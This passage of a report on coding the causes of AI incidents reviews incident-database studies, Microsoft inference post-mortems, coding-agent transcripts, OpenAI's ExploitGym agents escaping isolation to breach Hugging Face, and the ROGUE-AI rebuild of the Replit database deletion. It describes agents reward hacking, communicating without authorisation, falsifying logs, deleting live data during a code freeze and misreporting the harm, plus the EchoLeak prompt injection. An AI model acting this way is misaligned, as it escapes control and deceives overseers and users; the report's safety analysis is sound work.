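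The 84% figure is also less informative than it looks, because nearly any mistake at work could count as a lack of precision, and an incident that began with a mistake would not have happened without that mistake. The figure therefore shows little more than that most workplace incidents involve a system doing its task badly. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule out other contributing causes. When a lawyer files invented citations, for example, a more "practical" chatbot would have prevented the incident, but so would checking the citations.

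The study's rule for blaming developers is weaker still. It attributes a misaligned task occurrence to developers if the surveyed developers preferred a different trait from the workers. This accounts for 293 of 378 task occurrences, or 77.5%, although the text gives 73.6%. The study describes the unwanted traits as ones that developers deliberately designed, but its only evidence is the preferences of surveyed developers, and nothing connects them to the systems in the incidents. Every incident with the same task and trait also gets the same attribution, whoever built the system. In one incident, a South African legal team used a tool called Legal Genius, which invented case law for an urgent court filing. The tool's makers had allegedly trained it on South African precedents, so they presumably did not want it to invent cases.

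In the remaining 85 task occurrences, the system lacked a trait that both workers and developers wanted. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues say the cause is harder to trace in these cases and mention the limits of current AI as one possibility. Some may be capability gaps, and others may be process failures in which the developer wanted precision but never tested for it. The survey data are not enough to distinguish the two.

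The researchers also read some of the incidents closely and found direct evidence of design decisions. Amazon used software to manage its Flex delivery drivers and dismiss poor performers, with little human review. An engineer told a reporter that the programme's benefits far outweighed the "collateral damage". In another incident, engineers reported that the automation team could not turn off a bot that made faulty decisions about field deployments. Statements like these are much stronger support than the survey for the study's recommendation to involve workers early in the design of AI systems.

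### Labels that need a quotation

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to investors. They started with 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and kept those involving a company with suitable filings from before and after the event. Their published codebook leaves much less room for inference than GMF, whose annotators fill gaps in the record with general technical knowledge. For every label, the language model that codes the incident has to copy, word for word, the shortest supporting passage from the record or a linked article. If the passage does not appear in the source, the label is void. If no passage supports any value, the model has to enter "unknown" (or "unclear" in some fields) rather than use general knowledge.

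The codebook does not code cause. Three of its fields come close:

- **Impact layer** records where the harm first arose. In 1,107 incidents (58% of those in the breakdown), this was in the system's own output or behaviour. In 472 (25%), it was in people's interaction with the system, and in 315 (17%), in wider systems such as labour markets.
- **Relation to intended purpose** records whether the harm came from misuse or from the use that the provider intended. Harm from a system's errors, bias or design counts as intended use. The codebook tells coders not to judge whether anyone could have foreseen a misuse, because that is a legal question.
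- **Action autonomy** records whether a person approved the system's action before it took effect, could have stopped it, or had no part in it.

The autonomy field can record that no human check took place, but not whether a rule or ordinary practice called for one.

The record of an incident may contain little detail, as with a 2018 accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. An automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The codes are "lack of capability or robustness" for the risk type and "capability" for the impact layer. The second is based on a sentence in which a robot is given as the cause. Neither code covers why the machine hit the can or whether the warehouse had safe procedures for storing pressurised chemicals.

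Allmendinger and colleagues did not need a cause field because they were asking a different question. They found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They conclude that rules written to protect investors are not enough and that regulators should make such harms costly to companies.

The quotation rule would also be useful for coding omissions. News reports rarely mention a test that nobody ran, so the coder would have to enter "unknown" for many incidents. But the number of unknowns would show how far public records can support causal claims, and readers couldn't see this if the coder entered a best guess for each incident.

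### Fixes as evidence of cause

Reports that do not explain a failure may still describe what the company did afterwards, which can suggest whether a precaution already existed. Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example installs a speed limiter a week after the robot injures the worker. Speed limiters were already available, so the injury was probably a process failure. If the company instead spends two years developing a new kind of sensor, a capability gap is more plausible.

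In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) looked for such responses in 9,705 news articles from the same three databases. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini list the actions that each article explicitly mentioned, and about 6,900 articles (71%) mentioned at least one. The team then sorted the actions using an MIT taxonomy of risk mitigations drawn from published frameworks, adding nine subcategories for actions that did not fit. Each article could receive up to five labels. Of the 23,994 labels assigned, 9,629 (40%) belong to the new subcategories.

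Two of the new subcategories are incident investigation and training or support. The other seven are less helpful for finding a cause:

| New category | Subcategories | Value as evidence that a precaution existed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Removing a system or feature; limiting where people can use it | Low, because anyone can stop using a system |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Court and police action; regulation | Depends on whether a court or regulator identifies a missing precaution |
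| Economic, financial and market controls | Compensation; restrictions on sales | Low |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility or denying harm | None |

Withdrawing a system is poor evidence that a precaution was known because, as the first section explains, not using the system cannot count as one. For example, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after the chatbot's bad advice led to a refund claim, but that doesn't show that the airline knew how to run it safely. Categories from the original MIT taxonomy, such as testing, monitoring and data governance, are better evidence because they describe ways to keep using a system with less risk.

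Even a fix of this kind is weak evidence, since the company may have invented it in response to the incident, or the method may be old but the need for it unknown. Once a robot has failed to see a certain fabric, adding that fabric to its tests is easy, but this does not mean anyone could have known to test it earlier.

A fix may also be cosmetic. For an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, GPT-5-mini listed an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, age limits on some videos, thousands of people to flag content, and machine learning to find the worst content. An apology doesn't prevent failures. Human review was a known method, so expanding it suggests that YouTube could have done more earlier. But according to the article's headline, the app was "STILL" showing such videos, so the measures reported up to then had not solved the problem.

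Many fixes also go unreported. An article published the day after an accident cannot describe a repair made a month later, and a company may change its software without telling anyone. The 29% of articles with no action therefore include an unknown number of incidents that somebody fixed. The timing of a fix can also mislead. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Meta could have shut it down at any time, so the date reflects outside pressure more than the discovery of a remedy.

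The accuracy of the extraction is hard to assess. Popchanovska and colleagues reviewed 300 classified texts by hand and revised their instructions until they were satisfied, but they report no agreement statistic. The share of labels in each category changed by only 1 to 3% when they reworded the instructions, but a consistent model can still mislabel texts. They also count articles rather than events, so a widely reported event counts many times. They conclude that AI failures rarely come from isolated technical defects and usually combine weak design, insufficient validation and poor governance. This may well be true, but their labels classify responses and cannot show how often any of these causes occurred.

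### Omissions that coders saw and omissions they inferred

| Study | Who assigned the codes | Agreement on the failure or cause | Codes closest to an omission | Basis for those codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two authors | Not given | Improper use (23), unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency (3) | Visible for many improper uses, mostly inferred for unanticipated use |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Two team members | Alpha 0.67 | Governance or regulatory noncompliance (227), inadequate oversight (at most 8) | Visible where a regulator or court has acted |
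| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | GPT-5, checked by two researchers | Kappa 0.90 on traits; none on developers' responsibility | Mismatch attributed to developers (293 task occurrences) | Inferred from a survey |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Claude models, checked by a human coder | No code for cause | No human review of the system's action | Quoted passage |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, checked by the authors | No code for cause | None, only the later fix | Any omission has to be inferred from the fix |

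The omissions that coders could see tend to be ones where someone with authority had already compared what happened with a rule, so coders did not have to guess what the precaution was. When a court sanctions a lawyer for citing cases that do not exist, the ruling establishes both the duty to check and the failure to do so. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings after their parents had asked for them to be deleted.

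"Unanticipated use" applies when a developer fails to foresee a plausible use of its system. An outsider can see that the system had no safeguard against that use, but not whether the developer overlooked the use or foresaw it and decided to do nothing. Only internal documents or testimony would show which happened.

The generative AI study counts 23 incidents of improper use and 9 release failures by developers. The incidents of improper use are largely omissions by deployers, because the EU definition that Allmendinger and colleagues use counts a lawyer who relies on a chatbot for work as a deployer. The true ratio of deployer to developer omissions could be quite different, since omissions by users and deployers are easier to find than omissions by developers. For example, a lawyer's mistake appears in a public court file, but a developer's skipped test usually does not become public.

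The governance or regulatory noncompliance category, with 227 incidents (17%), comes closest in these studies to counting process failures, but it is one of the two categories that the coders most often confused with each other. A company can break a rule without the breach causing the harm, and the study claims only that the failures and harms occurred together. It also does not record who the developer or deployer was, so the 227 incidents cannot be divided between developers and deployers.

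## Causes coded from an operator's own records

A few coders have had access to internal company records that coders working from news reports cannot see. Microsoft engineers sorted an AI service's faults by cause and agreed with each other almost perfectly. Researchers with transcripts of thousands of coding-agent sessions agreed on the cause only about two-thirds of the time, because a transcript records what an agent did but often not why. After OpenAI's test agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, internal records made it possible to list the causes in detail, including several precautions that OpenAI had not taken.

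### Faults in a service that runs models

An inference service takes requests from customers' software, runs a finished AI model on them using a cluster of specialised processors, and sends back the answers. When something breaks, the customer gets an error or waits too long. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 such incidents at Microsoft, where they work. These were all the incidents from April to June 2025 that the company's tracking system rated severity 2 or 2.5, on a scale from 0 (most critical) to 4.

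For each incident, the team had the system's timestamps and resolution notes, runtime logs, and post-mortem reports, in which engineers describe what went wrong and how they fixed it. A rulebook sorted the incidents into four root-cause categories:

| Category | Examples from the rulebook | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failures | Bad machines, too little computing capacity, misconfigured deployment templates | 31 | 20% |
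| Model configuration failures | Invalid model weights, missing or wrong request headers, invalid output | 25 | 16% |
| Inference engine failures | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes, memory leaks | 94 | 60% |
| Operational failures | Misconfigured alerts, late detection, faulty rollouts | 6 | 4% |

If several factors contributed, the coder picked the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. This rule is easy to apply, but it makes the code depend on the order in which the summary's writer mentioned the factors.

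Two people tried a draft of the rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, settled their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To measure reliability, the team relabelled 31 incidents, about six from each engineer, and reached a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). Ranganathan and colleagues also report raw agreement of about 90%, which does not quite fit, because with these category shares, matching on 29 of 31 incidents (94%) gives a kappa of 0.89 and matching on 28 (90%) gives 0.83. Both kappas are high, but a random sample of 31 incidents would include only about one operational failure, so the kappa does not measure how reliably engineers recognise that category. Operational failures, such as alerts that nobody had set up properly, are among the most likely to be process failures.

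Faults like these are easier to code than a model's behaviour because the categories largely follow the parts of the system, and each part has its own logs. About 74% of the incidents produced the same generic server error, so the error code alone would not have identified the cause, but an engineer could check the machines, the configuration and the engine separately. Engineers have no comparable log for finding which part of a language model made it ignore an instruction.

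Engineers can also test a diagnosis by acting on it. When the team suspected that long requests were timing out because their connections went idle, it changed how the service kept connections alive, and one customer's timeout errors fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Ranganathan and colleagues call this only a directional association. In 75 of the 156 incidents, staff took no action or only monitored the service, often because the fault cleared by itself, so no fix could confirm the diagnosis.

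The coders also had less to work out, since they could often read an existing diagnosis. The kappa therefore measures how consistently engineers sort diagnoses, and it would be just as high if some of the post-mortems were wrong. Outsiders cannot check the post-mortems, because confidentiality agreements prevent Microsoft from sharing the incidents.

Even these records do not directly separate process failures from capability gaps. Misconfigured deployment templates and request headers account for about 28 incidents, or 18%. These are probably process failures, because automatic checks before deployment are an ordinary engineering practice and the team recommends more of them. But the roughly 27 cases of exhausted resources could have come both from demand the company should have planned for and from demand nobody could have forecast.

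### Transcripts of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project, following a developer's instructions. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects whose developers had made their logs public. Each session contains the developer's messages, the agent's replies and a trace of the agent's actions. These are users' records, so they show how an agent behaved but not how its maker trained it.

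The study covers breakdowns that became visible when the developer objected or made a correction. A first pass through the sessions with the language model GPT-5.4 produced 29,896 candidate episodes. A second pass with the same model removed 46% of them because the quoted evidence did not support the claim. More than half of the removed episodes failed because of gaps in the record. For example, the claim was often that an agent never carried out a task, when the agent could have done so outside the log. The second pass left 16,118 episodes, and two experts who reviewed a sample of 200 judged 93% to be genuine.

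GPT-5.4 then coded what went wrong in each episode, why, how bad the damage was, and whether anyone resolved it. As a check, two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes and settled their differences to create a reference answer:

| Question | Agreement between the two researchers | GPT-5.4's agreement with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cause | 0.65 | 0.72 |
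| Severity of the damage | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Where the damage occurred | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Whether the episode was resolved | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Who resolved it | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.82 |

These figures are shares of exact matches, not kappas. Tang and colleagues avoided kappa because one dominant category can make it low. That concern is fair for some of the questions but less so for the cause, where the largest category covers 36% of episodes. Given the category shares GPT-5.4 assigned, two coders would agree on the cause by chance in roughly 22% of cases, so agreement of 0.65 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.55, compared with 0.89 for the Microsoft engineers.

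Language models also disagreed about causes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed on the cause in 60% of the episodes they both coded. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about the cause in a separate request, instead of together with the other questions, its answer matched its earlier one in only 61% of 500 episodes. Tang and colleagues conclude that the judgement is inherently difficult.

The most common cause category, at 36% of episodes, is "instruction-following failure", which applies when an agent clearly received an instruction and did not follow it. The most common symptom is violating a developer's explicit constraint, and 74% of those episodes are assigned this cause, which adds almost no information beyond the symptom. Another 27% of all episodes are coded "cannot determine", and that share rises to about half when an agent wrote faulty code or wrongly claimed that its work was finished.

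The cause of an incident can be debatable even when the transcript contains everything relevant. In one case, a developer asked an agent whether a web page could have pagination. The agent built a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. GPT-5.4 coded the cause as an underspecified instruction, which puts the fault in the request. Faulting the agent for not asking what the developer wanted would be just as reasonable, because either a clearer request or a question from the agent would have prevented the misunderstanding. A coder's choice between the two causes depends partly on whose behaviour the coder thinks should change.

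Tang and colleagues want future logs to include more, such as snapshots of the project's state. Snapshots would probably resolve many of the "cannot determine" cases, especially those involving faulty code. They would not settle the pagination case or explain why an agent ignores a clear instruction. Identifying a cause means judging what would have happened if something had been different, which even a complete transcript does not record.

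### Which records bear on which cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out what an investigator would need in order to test such claims. They borrow from the way that aviation and other industries investigate human error, and they treat an incident as the end of a chain with three kinds of cause:

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Main records needed |
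|---|---|---|
| System factors: development choices that stay the same from one use to the next | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools (scaffolding) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, a log of changes for each version |
| Contextual factors: conditions of the particular use | The task, the tools, and the information that the agent received | User prompts, web pages or emails that the agent read, the tools' versions, permissions and errors |
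| Cognitive errors: flaws in how the agent handled the task | Observation, understanding, decision-making, and carrying out actions | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

The model's reasoning, responses and actions can also provide evidence about the other two kinds of cause. Investigators of a serious incident may need access to the same version of the model to rerun the events.

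Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, and Ezell and colleagues argue that they arise from the system and its context. "Cognitive error" describes observable behaviour and does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does. An investigator can assign causes of all three kinds to one incident, whereas Microsoft's engineers had to choose one.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported before Microsoft fixed it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant disclose confidential data. Public information suggests that the scaffolding failed to filter the email, that the assistant had access to an inbox containing malicious text, and that the model handled the text wrongly. It does not show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's request or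 recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might show this, though Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

A developer with all the records can still be unsure what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could say only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

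The three kinds of cause in Ezell and colleagues' framework describe the agent and its surroundings, with no obvious place for a manager who sees an alert and lets the agent continue. The aviation scheme they cite as an example has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation.

News-based archives such as the AIID contain almost none of the records in the table. Annotators using the GMF taxonomy attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks to distributional bias. Ezell and colleagues point out that an investigator with the developer's records could check whether the instructions given to human raters had led to biased feedback. Developers have little incentive to share such records unless the law requires it, and the records may not last. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can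 arrange for the companies to store nothing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

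OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

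The two reports support the following list of contributing causes:

| Type | Contributing cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved problem of model behaviour | Reward hacking, or seeking credit for a task without doing it as intended | OpenAI finds it in all current frontier models. Cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model. |
| Unsolved problem of model behaviour | Persistence on impossible tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. |
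| Unsolved problem of model behaviour | Unauthorised communication between agents | In rare cases, agents improvised ways to communicate during training, and training reinforced this. |
| Unsolved problem of model behaviour | Probing the surrounding systems when the intended tools failed | Agents sometimes received rewards for this in training, and it became more frequent. |
| Lapse in known isolation practice | A shared credential | Many test runs used the same login to a service that supplied software packages. |
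| Lapse in known isolation practice | A shared service that became a route out | The agents had no direct internet access but could reach a service that had it. |
| Lapse in known isolation practice | Warnings that did not stop the tests | An internal team saw unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop. |
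| Lapse in known isolation practice | Incomplete monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work, not research runs. |

Behaviour with an "unsolved" cause can still be influenced. OpenAI found in early experiments that the system prompt and surrounding software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Leaving out the 198 unsolved tasks would have removed one of the main triggers, though some of them may be solvable but very hard. But no method known at the time would reliably have stopped a model from cheating, and OpenAI acknowledges that some reward hacks still slip through.

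The second group differs because OpenAI's own report describes limited access rights, isolation and strong authentication as security fundamentals. The clearest lapse was the response to warnings. On 5 July, staff found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of the package service. They took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not realised how significant the agents' communication was.

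OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight bias is a risk in judging that response, because OpenAI considers this the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Staff who saw odd messages in May could hardly have predicted an attack on another company. But by 5 July they had much stronger evidence, and keeping the tests offline would not have required new research.

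The flaws that the agents exploited in the package service don't fit neatly into either group. Nobody knew about them beforehand, so neither OpenAI nor the service's developer could have repaired them. But standard practice is to put several independent barriers around a risky system, because any one of them may contain an unknown flaw. The incident as a whole was therefore probably a process failure, even though some of the behaviour behind it has no complete remedy. Users of Hugging Face and other services also contributed by leaving login credentials exposed online, which the agents used.

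The evidence for the two groups is not equally strong. METR's transcripts independently confirm much of what the agents did, including the communication and the role of impossible tasks. The evidence for the lapses in isolation comes mainly from OpenAI's own account, because the agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's response. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the claim that training reinforced it depends on OpenAI's review of its own records. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for causes by rebuilding reported agent incidents offline, with and without the reported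 cause.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but in their written reasoning they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. For the same reason, some agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An operator's logs are therefore weaker evidence when the system under investigation can alter them.

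### What a coder could have learned from the news

News coverage alone would not have supported this list. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. When OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described how the intrusion had unfolded, but not why OpenAI's isolation had failed. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had been looking for test answers, an explanation that METR later revised.

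The missed warnings became news on 26 August, when Axios published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), based on OpenAI's own technical report. The OECD monitor's four-day window for gathering articles would have closed more than a month earlier.

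## Testing a reported cause by rebuilding the incident

The codings described so far take an incident's cause from a document, such as a news article, a transcript or an engineer's post-mortem. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) test the reported cause instead. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds an incident offline in two versions, one with the condition reported as the cause and one without it, and runs AI agents on both. If the agents do the reported harm only when the condition is present, the condition can cause that harm. The study covers only agents that act through software, such as coding assistants. Rebuilding one of their incidents and testing it on five models costs about $3.

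### The Replit deletion

The study's running example is an incident on Replit, a service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice called "vibe coding". In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit and posted about it as he went. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

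The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written record, nevertheless mentions "permanent data loss".

SaaStr lists five problems in its own account. It says the biggest was that the agent had direct access to the live database while developing the app. Nobody at SaaStr had realised that the development and live versions used the same database. The other problems were that the agent kept making changes during a code freeze (a ban on changes), made false statements about recovery, and had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and that users had no way to plan with it without putting their code at risk. Most of these problems come from Replit's decisions about how to build its platform. Lemkin could also have looked up the rollback feature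 himself, since The Stack found it in Replit's quick-start guide.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* includes five press articles but not SaaStr's account. Much of the coverage repeated the agent's own explanation that it had "panicked". Wang and colleagues disregard such explanations. An agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm. ROGUE-AI therefore uses code to check the files, database rows and sent messages after each session.

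### From a report to an experiment

A language model first turns the record into a claim with five parts and ties each part to a sentence in the report. For Replit, the rebuilt incident looks like this:

| Part of the claim | In the rebuilt Replit incident |
|---|---|
| Task | A user asks the agent to repair a broken search for executives |
| Environment | A software project in a sealed container, with a standing instruction that declares a code freeze |
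| Hazard | Testing and the live app share one database, and the test setup recreates the table of executives |
| Harmful action | The agent runs the tests to check its repair |
| Harm | The 1,206 live records are gone |

The matched control has the same task, tools and code freeze, but not the hazard. An agent that runs the tests there does no damage. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two versions:

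effect of the hazard = P(harm | hazard put in place) − P(harm | hazard removed)

An archive cannot show how likely harm is with or without the hazard, because it holds the sessions that went wrong and almost none of the similar sessions that went well. Because the experimenters added the hazard themselves, the difference in harm cannot come from something that tends to accompany shared databases in real life, such as inexperienced users. Across all the rebuilt incidents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%), an effect of about 18 percentage points.

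The difference means something only if the two versions are a fair comparison and the rebuild resembles the report. Each rebuild has to pass these checks before the main runs begin:

1. A scripted agent that behaves recklessly must do the harm when the hazard is present and must do none in any control.
2. A scripted agent that behaves carefully must do no harm in either version.
3. A language model with instructions to be reckless must be able to reach the hazard. Otherwise a harmless result might only mean that the hazard was out of reach.
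4. The files, tools and instructions in the two versions must be identical at the start, except for the hazard.
5. The rebuild must not add a rule, a prohibition or pressure that the report does not mention.

Coding agents built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 rebuilt the incidents, and a model from another company reviewed each result. In a separate test, the reviews and checks rejected all 8 builds that had a known fault, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. Seven of the final replications still had no control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard. Another 4 contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in the incident reports, though removing it made almost no difference to the harm.

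These checks cannot fill in facts that nobody published. The Stack points out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty, but in the rebuild it deletes the records by running tests. The closest support for this in the press is The Register's report that Replit could not guarantee to run a test without deleting a database. The rebuild therefore tests a plausible version of the Replit incident, which may differ from what happened.

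The main runs also used different models from Lemkin's agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records in 66 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted them in one of three sessions in the study's own simple setup, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, it stopped to ask for permission all three times. The shared database was dangerous, but whether an agent deleted the records depended on the model and the product around it.

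### From 253 incidents to 108 replications

Wang and colleagues collected 253 publicly reported agent incidents. Language models checked the records against primary sources, corrected 76 of them and found 2 that conflicted with their sources. Since nearly a third of the records needed correction, coding incidents from unchecked records risks carrying over their errors. After verification, 244 incidents remained. Of these, 199 were eligible for rebuilding because an action the agent chose caused the harm and reproducing it did not require training a model.

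The eligible incidents fall into 38 classes, each a combination of a setting (such as coding or payments) and a root cause. The team used a fixed rule to pick the one or two incidents with the strongest evidence from each class, ranking a company's own post-mortem above news reports. They rebuilt all but one of these and added others from the same classes, for a total of 108 replications of 96 incidents.

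Five models from four companies each ran three times in every version of each replication. Depending on the model, they did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard present and in at most 1% of control sessions. These rates do not estimate how often agents fail at work, because every session with a hazard started from a situation in which an agent had reportedly failed before. They are also averages over very different cases. All five models did harm in 18 replications, none did in 51, and they split on the remaining 39. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models only 2%.

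The study's headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications. This is much higher than the success rate of the main runs:

| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| Supported in the main runs | 32 |
| Suggestive in the main runs (weaker evidence) | 23 |
| Harm in the main runs, but no control for comparison | 2 |
| No harm in the main runs; an older or weaker model later did the harm | 23 |
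| No harm in the main runs; harm after later changes to the rebuild | 16 |
| Never reproduced | 12 |

The first five rows total 96 of 108 (89%). The main runs alone reproduced 57 (53%). A single harmful session by any model counted as a reproduction.

The 23 cases with older or weaker models include an accidental transfer of cryptocurrency worth $441,000, which Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B repeated. Wang and colleagues describe these as mistakes that current models no longer make. The other 16 cases needed repairs, such as more turns for the agent to finish its work. A repair was supposed to restore only what the report stated, but 8 of the 16 worked after the team added product details missing from the reports. Each control received the same change, so the comparison stayed fair. The search was still one-sided, because the team looked for changes that would make failed replications succeed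 but not for equally plausible ones that would make successful replications fail.

A failed replication is weak evidence against a report. If five models run three times each and do no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 20% (the upper end of the 95% interval). Of the 12 incidents the team never reproduced, 7 involved deleted data or cloud systems, and the reports on those 7 described the harmful command but little of what led up to it.

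GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records without seeing the first versions, which showed how much the results depend on the builder. One new build failed its tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm in 11 of 30 sessions with the other ten, and in 11 of 33 with the originals. No harm occurred in the control sessions of either set. But the two versions agreed on whether an incident repeated in only 6 of 11 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. Chance explains some of the disagreement, since an agent that does harm 40% of the time will do none in three sessions about one time in five. The rest presumably comes from details that each builder had to invent. The overall finding that such hazards cause harm therefore seems more reliable than the result for any one incident.

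### Root causes as mistakes by the agent

The study also codes causes in the ordinary way. Two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, read a summary of each incident and chose a root cause from a fixed list. Every definition completes the sentence "the agent's action produced the harm because...":

| Root cause | Definition, shortened | All 199 eligible incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
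|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | It pursued its goal by leaving its scope | 27 | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 | 7 |
| Five other causes | Following untrusted instructions (82 of the 199), using a malicious component (21), stating false facts (6), making an error worse while recovering (2), giving in to persuasion (1) | 112 | 11 |

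The two columns differ so much because researchers demonstrated 89 of the 199 incidents, and they mostly study prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Among the 72 incidents that harmed people or companies in practice, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Someone who read only the first column would conclude that attackers are the main problem.

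The labels are moderately reliable. Cohen's kappa between the two models ranged from 0.65, on whether a decision by the agent caused the harm, to 0.88, on who the adversary was. GPT-5.6-luna settled the 134 incidents where they disagreed. One of the researchers then reviewed the finished labels for 30 incidents and agreed with every root cause, but did not code the incidents independently. When GPT-5.6-luna coded the 72 real-world incidents again without seeing the labels, it chose the same root cause in 55 (kappa 0.70). Because it had already settled some of the original disagreements, a coder new to the incidents might have matched fewer.

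When two causes fit, the coder has to pick the one closest to the agent's decision. This rule, like the similar one in the study of children, keeps the decisions of companies and managers out of the label. The Replit agent broke a code freeze, which is the guide's example of instruction disregard. It also acted on the live database, which fits wrong target. Neither label reflects that Replit had put development and live data in one database, or that the platform could not enforce a freeze.

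The eligibility rules work in the same direction, because they exclude incidents that a vendor's own infrastructure caused. Unchecked authority is the only cause that refers to a missing precaution, and coders may use it only when no other cause fits. The 21 incidents with that label are therefore the minimum number in which a precaution was missing. An agent that deletes the wrong database has usually also lacked a confirmation step, but coders label the incident a wrong target. For both causes, Wang and colleagues recommend that the agent's operator keep live credentials out of its reach and require a person to approve destructive commands and payments.

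The hazard that the builders remove from the control is often something a person or company had set up, like the shared database. ROGUE-AI therefore covers two kinds of cause for each incident. The label gives the agent's mistake, while the experiment tests the surrounding condition, which is closer to what this report calls a root cause.

### Several causes for one harmful step

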